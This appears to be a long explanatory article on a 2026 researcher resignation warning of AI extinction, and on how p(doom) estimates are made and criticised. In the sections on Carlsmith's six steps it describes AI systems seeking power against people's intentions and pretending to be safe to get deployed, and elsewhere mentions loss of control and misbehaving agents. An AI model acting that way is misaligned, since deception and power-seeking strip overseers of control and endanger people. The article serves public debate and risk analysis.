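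Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, who cites Lichtenberg. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff, also writing in a personal capacity, said they too thought the labs should slow down.

This is good corroboration of what people at Anthropic think, but it is weaker for OpenAI. Marks wrote about "AI developers" in general but worked at only one of the two companies. The OpenAI staff agreed about slowing down, which a person can favour without believing that AI will kill people.

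### Christiano's new role

Paul Christiano was the best-known alignment researcher to speak that week. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented him and Hinton as backing Coxon. Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable". But Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) explains why he took a post at OpenAI and does not mention Coxon.

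Christiano wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He argued that once AI can do all of AI research, algorithms might advance more in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Semafor noted that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. That makes his alarm more informative than that of someone who has always expected disaster.

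According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined the board of the Foundation, which is the nonprofit, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. The post still gives him some influence, because the Foundation controls the company and the committee oversees safety across both. News reports got the job slightly wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, and Semafor had him joining a "nonprofit safety team". Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

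The exit agreements of 2024 came up again in the discussion under his statement. In reply to a question, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never addressed it publicly. He said he now held no OpenAI equity. One critic, also previously affiliated with the company, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

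### Warnings from before the thread

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) two days before Coxon resigned. paddo lists his line "This is a time that calls for extreme caution" among the responses to the thread, but it comes from that essay. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

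Pachocki came close to confirming what Coxon would write about the race, though he did not mention extinction. He said OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He did not think that greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. On the day of Coxon's thread, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

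Sam Altman is harder to count as a supporter. Axios reported that in late July he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Its report on the thread paraphrased OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, as having said days earlier that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase, but did not quote him. The week before the thread, he talked to Bloomberg Television about the public's unease over AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* quotes him blaming some of that unease on the industry's failure to explain the benefits: "The industry has done a terrible job of this on the whole".

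Far more people signed the July staff letter than backed the thread, but the letter makes a milder claim. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It does not mention extinction, and it asks only for the means to slow down later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is extreme, considered the vagueness deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Both descriptions seem fair. Because the letter is so vague, a signature is poor evidence that someone expects AI to kill everyone.

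OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Several people from the 2024 dispute signed it, including Leike, Schulman, Nanda and Sutskever.

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing after the first day, when it had 1,134 names. On 29 July the letter's site showed 1,171 at one point, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224. Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of 30 July. Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August, which is the highest dated count, so a figure of 1,400 would have to be later or rounded up. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed "more than 1,100" in September, which was true but six weeks out of date.

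The February resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, belongs in this list only loosely. paddo counts it as the "same warning" as Leike's and Coxon's, but AI was only one of the crises that worried Sharma. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, he feared that humanity's power was outgrowing its wisdom. In a footnote he called the situation a "poly-crisis" and cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", a philosophical movement about the collapse of shared values. Gizmodo complained that he never named the perils he meant. His letter shows that he was deeply unhappy about the state of the world, but it isn't evidence that he expected AI to cause human extinction.

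### Fear and the share sales

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon posted. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list at more than $1 trillion, probably the following year. Critics suspected that the warnings were advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors.

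Coxon is a bad fit for the theory that people warn of AI doom to raise AI companies' valuations. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did keep his shares in OpenAI, which many people who cite his sacrifice leave out, so he still stood to profit if such warnings raise valuations. But he had just called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested that a temporary ban on improving its main product might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise the value of his shares.

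Critics who call the warnings marketing have a better case against the colleagues who backed him, because Hubinger and Marks still worked for a company that was about to go public. But an advertiser would have said only that "our product is incredibly powerful", whereas Hubinger also told the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Marks wrote that AI systems "frequently severely misbehave". Such statements could put off investors a few weeks before a listing. Anthropic will also have to describe its risks in its prospectus, and its alignment lead has now publicly stated one of them.

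Some critics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. paddo attributes this to an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. Coxon clearly planned his publicity, as almost anyone with a message would. Others called him a Democratic operative, but Marcus found no real evidence of this.

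Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, also charges that the warnings serve as marketing, though he accepts that the staff believe what they say. He argues that a decade of such warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. This is hard to test, since the models and the companies' revenues were also growing. If he is right, worried people have good reason to reconsider their tactics, but this has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

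In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport also takes the staff to be sincere and guesses that they are strongly influenced by an ideology. He says many people at these companies expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it, and see themselves as its prophets. He thinks the actual hazard is limited to agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and with their safety limits removed. He thinks the companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue.

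That would be a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. But Newport assumes Hubinger was talking about these agents, when Hubinger had referred explicitly to "alignment for superintelligence", and nobody has built a superintelligence. Newport also writes that the Anthropic staff "declared that they have no interest in stopping", although Marks had just written that many of them desperately wanted to slow down.

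### No documents

The reporter Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini thought the thread was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything, because it gave regulators nothing to act on. She slightly overstated her case in saying that he proposed no legislation, since he raised the idea of a temporary ban, though in half a sentence and with no details.

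The day after his thread, Coxon largely conceded the point about evidence, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Axios still called him a whistleblower in its headline, though the word normally means someone who reveals something an employer has hidden.

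Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was a criticism of the companies' open strategy, which he thought was reckless, not an accusation of secret misconduct. He didn't need leaked emails to make this argument, because Pachocki and Marks had described much the same strategy under their own names. He could have documented executives' private fear but did not, so outsiders have to take his word for it, along with the word of the colleagues who vouched for him.

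### Who chooses to work on safety

Hubinger, Marks and Christiano have all built careers on making AI safe. People who think AI is harmless rarely choose that work, so the three may have been worried before they saw anything at a lab. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded lab. Such a company will also attract worried people to every department.

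The July letter gives a rough way to see this. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn on the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's employees signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times that of Google DeepMind's. About 96% of the staff at the three companies had not signed, but this doesn't show that they were unworried, because the letter was one day old and the headcounts include people in sales and accounting. The figures do mean that Anthropic's alignment researchers are not a representative sample of "the people building AI".

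Coxon is a partial exception, because he worked on capabilities. But he had chosen to move to Anthropic only four months earlier and may already have been worried.

Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned could have two explanations. Senior people see more of the unreleased models, and what they see may frighten them. Or the people who joined these companies early, when few others took the subject seriously, may have been the most worried to begin with and have since been promoted. Marks gave no figures that would help decide between them.

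Marcus draws the most useful distinction, rightly treating the thread as strong evidence of what people at the AI companies believe but weak evidence about the future. He thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people commonly think at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he counts Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he sees less reason to believe that people at these companies understand "how the world works beyond their technical expertise", and a prediction that everyone will die depends heavily on how the world works. The technical claims fall somewhere in between. When Hubinger says there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing the state of his own field, which few people are better placed to judge.

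### Anthropic's reply

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered the Associated Press on the first day, Huamani reported. Anthropic later told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement did not contradict Coxon, since safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry and still be inadequate.

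On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with ..." His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published the day before, opens with two of Coxon's worries, recursive self-improvement ("including at Anthropic") and the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei's agreement made it very difficult to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood the company, but the two differed on the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to paddo's summary of the essay, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. A private company would then decide how fast to approach superintelligence, which Coxon had said no private company should do.

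## The probabilities voiced, and how such numbers are made

In 2025, a year before he said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 the same stories carried both that figure and Hubinger's "more than 10%". The two men were estimating different things, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's chief executive feared extinction more than the head of its alignment science team did, although a reader could easily conclude that.

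These are the best-known individual estimates, in order of date:

| Speaker | Date | Number | Event | Period | Assumes superintelligence is built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | April 2021 | about 5% | AI permanently takes power from humanity | by 2070 | No |
| Yann LeCun | early 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none reported | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | early 2024 | 20% | AI wipes out humanity | unclear | Not stated |
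| Roman Yampolskiy | early 2024 | 99.999999% | AI wipes out humanity | none reported | Not stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | Advanced AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | none reported | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | none reported | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Not stated |
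| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | No |

### Where the figures come from

The three figures from early 2024 come secondhand from TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which collected the estimates circulating at the time. It put LeCun below 0.01% and explained this as less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. In 2026 Axios reported that he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much looser standard, because someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century could agree with it and still put AI at 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% in TechRadar's list.

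Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was at 99.999999% in that list and at 99.99% in Axios two years later. The second figure implies a chance of human survival 10,000 times higher than the first. Nobody has evidence that could show which is more accurate, so both are best read as expressing his near certainty that humanity will not survive.

Musk has given about the same probability for different events. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that with AI there was "some chance that it will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10% or 20%. In October he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10–20% chance that it "goes bad", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. *Experts are highly concerned* reproduces another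 answer, in which he called the annihilation of humanity by killer robots within five to ten years "20% likely, maybe 10%". AI could go bad in many ways that leave people alive, so a careful forecaster would give "goes bad" a higher number than annihilation. Because Musk deferred to Hinton, their two rows in the table are not independent opinions.

TechRadar's list put Hinton's estimate at 10% within twenty years. His thirty-year estimate dates from 27 December 2024, when The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported it as a more pessimistic forecast. Judging by the arithmetic below, it may have been nearly the same forecast over a longer period.

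Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or "catastrophically" harm humanity appeared in a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. The report gives no date for either outcome. He thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, whereas before joining OpenAI he had predicted 2050. In August 2026 his estimate was still 70%, this time for things going "horribly wrong", and Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, warned readers not to take it for a probability of extinction.

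Axios has also reported that Amodei puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%, so his best-known figure, 25%, is the top of his range.

Hubinger's number is the easiest to trace because he posted it on X under his own name. Taken literally, his post gave a more than 10% chance that AI *could* kill all humans. Everyone took him to mean the chance that it will, which is surely right. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how it would happen.

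Tables like this one leave out people who won't give a number. Christiano gave no percentage when he warned about loss of control. Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. When The Conversation asked five experts in October 2025 whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. People who think the idea is confused have little reason to pick a percentage, so a list of percentages will probably make the field look more worried than it is.

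### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

Extinction is only one of the ways things could go really, really badly, so a person's probability of extinction can be much lower than their probability of the wider event, but not higher. Amodei's 25% is consistent with a 24% chance of extinction or a 1% chance, and Kokotajlo's 70% is consistent with any chance up to 70%. Either of them could consider human extinction more or less likely than Hubinger does, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

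A second difficulty is that it's often unclear whether a speaker's figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there's a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it is built. Asked how dangerous superintelligence is, she says 20%. Asked for the chance of extinction by AI within ten years, she says 10%. If those answers came from two different people, readers could mistake them for a disagreement. Of the people in the table, only Hubinger and Carlsmith make it reasonably clear that their figure allows for superintelligence not being built, Hubinger by stating it without an "if" and Carlsmith by showing his working.

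### Ten years and thirty years

Different periods are easier to deal with, at least on paper. Suppose the risk is the same every year. If p is the probability of extinction over T years, the chance of surviving all T years is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving any single year is (1 − p)^(1/T). Surviving t years means surviving t single years in a row. The probability of extinction over t years is therefore

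1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

If the risk is constant over time, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is equivalent to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, in thirty. Hinton's 10–20% in thirty years is equivalent to about 3.5–7.2% in ten, which is lower than Hubinger's figure.

The formula also makes Hinton's change of mind look smaller, because a 10% risk over twenty years is equivalent to 14.6% over thirty, near the middle of his later range. Musk's answer about killer robots implies a ten-year risk of 10% if he meant 10% in ten years, but 36% if he meant 20% in five. Kokotajlo's and Amodei's figures cannot be converted without a time period.

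Some disagreements are too large for any of this to explain. Even if LeCun's 0.01% were a yearly risk, it would come to about 0.1% over a decade, which is still a hundredth of Hubinger's figure.

A constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth this decade as last, but a poor one for AI. Hubinger is worried about future, self-improving systems, so nearly all of his 10% must fall in the years when he expects them. If they arrive within the decade and humanity survives it, most of the danger may be over, and his thirty-year figure might be 12% rather than 27%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is just as deadly but expects it in 2045 could report close to 0% for the next ten years. Hinton and Hubinger may therefore disagree mostly about when superintelligence will arrive.

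Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is so hard that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone in each decade, and an 80% chance that it is easy and AI will kill nobody. The risk in the first decade is 10%, the same as Hubinger's figure. Over three decades it is 17.5%, well below 27%, because each decade people survive makes it more likely that alignment is easy.

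### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of the people in the table did not explain how they reached their probabilities. The main exception is Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His 2021 paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them.

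He divided the route from such systems to disaster into six steps, all by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had already happened. That assumption is what allows him to multiply them together. The last two columns show what happens to someone who is ten percentage points more pessimistic at every step, with a limit of 100%:

| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Ten points higher | Product so far |
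|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power against people's intentions and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
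| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 12.7% |

Because he shows his working, readers can see where they disagree with him. Step 1 is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report and invites readers to replace with theirs. His 20% doubt about step 2 comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do most useful work without any system that plans.

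Carlsmith put step 3 at 40%. He expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build, because developers select systems for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought that might be manageable. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive enough to use. Only a system that cared about being deployed would have reason to pretend to be safe, and it might be caught. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment.

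At step 4 he expected warning shots, and companies have many selfish reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and step 5 requires a far greater disaster than that. He still gave it 40%, because a world that had already failed at the first four steps would be in a dire position. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about step 6.

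Step 6 is also where the estimate parts company with Hubinger's. Carlsmith's 5% is for existential catastrophe, not for extinction alone.

A person could hardly say whether they think step 3 is 40% or 50% likely. Yet raising every step by ten percentage points increases the final risk to about 13%, and lowering every step by ten reduces it to 1.6%. Two people whose opinions are that hard to tell apart from Carlsmith's can therefore differ nearly eightfold on the final risk. His own tests, with low and high guesses at each step, gave an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, "depending on my mood".

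Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the product too low, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. He tried a version with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but this is only a weak check because he had deliberately made his numbers agree across the versions. The same bias can also make disaster look too likely. Someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and cautiously gives each 90%, gets a 47% chance of disaster.

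The product also misses routes that don't follow the six steps. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for other ways AI might seize power, and he left out people deliberately misusing AI. He also saw a reason the estimate might be too high, because he generally suspected that stories this specific about the future usually turn out wrong. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

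Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that averages mislead when the probability at each step is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, because a few combinations of very high values pull the average up while most combinations come out low. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, with better than even odds that the true risk is below 3%. Bates is right that the results are skewed, but the average is still the number that matters for deciding how careful to be. If there's a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably low, yet the overall chance of disaster is 5.9%.

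### How Carlsmith's number rose

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. The note doesn't give revised figures for the six steps, so we can't tell what changed his mind. A small change could have been enough, as the ten-point exercise shows. Someone who now regards the first two steps as settled, because powerful AI agents exist and companies are competing to improve them, would get 9.9% without changing any of Carlsmith's other numbers.

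Carlsmith's "more than 10%" from 2022 and Hubinger's from 2026 are the same figure but mean different things. His estimate covered 48 years, which is about 2% per decade at a constant yearly risk, and it included futures in which people survive.

By November 2025, Carlsmith was more worried and less specific. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about his new job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI, he put a "double-digit" probability on this technology destroying humanity's entire future, but did not say when or how it would happen. He attributed part of his pessimism to the most promising plan for safe superintelligence he could find, which he had spent much of the year writing up. It came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for people.

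Elsewhere Carlsmith has discussed how such estimates change. When a new model improves on the last one, many people who weren't worried become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but a person who can already predict that the next model will worry them should be more worried today. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% and expects a 50% chance of seeing something next year that will raise their estimate to 15%. Those beliefs contradict each other, because half of 15% is already 7.5%, and their estimate can't fall below zero in the other half of cases. The person can resolve the contradiction either by raising their estimate now or by deciding that the next model shouldn't frighten them so much, so the argument does not show that the danger is high.

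### The case against using the numbers

Carlsmith published his figures to help people disagree productively, and warned against putting much weight on them. In the summer of 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor went further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such probabilities at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a standard that comes from politics as much as from statistics. Unlike a gambler betting on a horse, a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain its decision, including to the people it harms. If a state forbids companies to release AI models openly because of a forecast, it should be able to show those companies where the forecast came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of doing that and think all three fail.

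The first way is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. There is no suitable group of past cases for extinction by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these has any bearing on whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

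A comment under the forum post *AI Might Kill Everyone* shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of comparison. The commenter started from the lifetime of a typical mammal species, about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years. Because people are harder to wipe out than most mammals, the commenter lowered this to 1 in 10 million, a million times below Hubinger's figure. But that starting rate comes from species that never built anything more intelligent than themselves, and the worry is that people will. Other people start from what happened to chimpanzees when a more intelligent species appeared. Carlsmith found that comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

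The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind this far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimates. The computing estimates also don't address whether people could control such an AI.

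The remaining basis for trust is the forecaster's judgement. People might reasonably trust an unexplained forecast from someone who is usually right, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that being right about elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They likewise wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also use a thought experiment to argue that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers.

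Narayanan and Kapoor compared two hypothetical forecasters. The first gives the true probability of every event. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so puts a one-in-a-million danger at 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, by less than one percentage point. Giving the first forecaster a 95% chance of the better score would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the first's average advantage is of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, while luck makes individual scores vary by far more. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively.

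Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical on the 99% where they agree, and the luck on those questions cancels out. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would need to concern events rarer than 1%. People could conceivably run a tournament that big, but they could not find 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction and already have answers. So the scoring argument is weaker than it looks, and the main problem is the lack of comparable cases.

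Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They accept that people might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, on the grounds that whoever wants restrictions has to justify the restrictions. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether the true risk is higher or lower than the estimates.

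Their last worry is that if people take the numbers seriously, even a minuscule chance of extinction will outweigh everything else, because extinction would prevent every future human life. They compare this argument with Pascal's wager. They also doubt that most people understand what a small probability means. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. This suggests that they have a rough threshold of their own, near 0.015%.

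### Replies, and what has changed since

In the discussion under the essay on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which they had promised to defend in a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, Englander asked, how can anyone be confident about that? The objection seems right, since a government that declines to act is also relying on some view of how large the danger is. Englander was happy with their proposal to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought such policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

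Another commenter raised a problem that affects every figure in the table. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline, because the danger exists only through what people do. Companies also work on making their systems controllable in any case, since customers want products that follow instructions. A person who says 10% might mean 10% if safety work stops, 10% on the present course, or 10% after allowing for the alarm that the number itself will cause. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was describing the first case when she warned Fortune (2026) about what happens "if we don't do anything to mitigate that".

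In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who disclosed working at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended probabilities for rare and unprecedented events as useful in general and for policy in particular. According to a summary posted with the paper, people can use numbers to check who has been consistently right about AI progress, and numbers work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. That is a good argument for asking Hubinger what AI will be able to do in 2028, but it gives less support to his extinction figure, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if extinction occurred.

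Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) was harsher, accusing the pair of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Everyone who makes choices about the future has such beliefs, and refusing to state them only hides them. Carlsmith made this point more gently in 2021, writing that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts.

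Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they deny that one person's degree of belief gives a government grounds to restrict somebody else. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different questions. A researcher deciding whether to quit Anthropic can sensibly act on a private estimate of 10%. Repeating that estimate won't persuade someone whose own is 0.01%, so a legislator who wants to ban a product needs reasons that can. Carlsmith's six steps come closer to providing them, since a sceptic can at least say which step is wrong.

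By 2026 some of the people associated with the numbers described them much as the critics had. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and giving a "gut feeling". This is consistent with his remark to the BBC about Hubinger's 10% if he meant that it is one defensible guess among many. Most readers would take a much stronger claim from "10% to 20%" in a headline. Ibrahim said in August that the odds of extinction were above zero but was cautious about an exact percentage. She was just as sceptical of Musk's prediction that money will no longer matter by 2036. Axios, which had printed many p(doom) figures, wrote that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds.

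Another Axios article said that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were frightened, but Boeing's engineers would base their estimate on decades of crash records, and AI researchers have no comparable data.

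## How the warnings spread

Hubinger gave the 10% figure in a reply to a colleague's thread on X. Within about two days, US senators were reacting to the warning, and at least one website had attributed the figure to Coxon in a headline. Leike's 2024 complaint took months to reach Congress, and by then it had become a dispute about employment contracts.

### The route in 2024

Leike posted his thread on 17 May 2024, and reporters covered it the same day. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's two most senior leaders, replied on the 18th and defended the company's record, so paddo's claim that earlier resignations met with "silence from the building" is wrong about this one. The real difference, as Fortune (2026) points out, is that in 2026 current employees publicly confirmed some of what the departing researcher had said.

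The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June, and Kokotajlo gave reporters his 70% estimate that month. Later in the summer, Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman to ask about exit agreements and the freedom to raise concerns. The bills that followed were about whistleblowers.

Attention had shifted from Leike's complaints to contracts because the complaints were hard to check and legislators know how to regulate contracts. The open letter mentioned human extinction, but that part made little progress in Congress.

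### The route in 2026

In 2026, Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). Embedded copies of his first post are timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September. If that is universal time, he posted just after 5 p.m. on the 8th in California, which would explain some of the confusion over the date.

Colleagues responded within hours. The Next Web published a story about seven and a half hours after the post that already quoted Hubinger. Over three days, the news site Zeteo collected statements from eight other researchers, six of whom still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Zeteo's writers were critical, asking why they had all taken so long to speak out.

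Television coverage followed almost at once. CBS Evening News posted a TikTok clip with Hubinger's words. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) dates the clip to 8 September, though that would have left very little time to post it before midnight in New York. On the night of 9 September, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was less scared of today's models than of people using AI to "make itself more intelligent". Hinton appeared on BBC Newsnight the same day. By then Coxon had a Wikipedia article.

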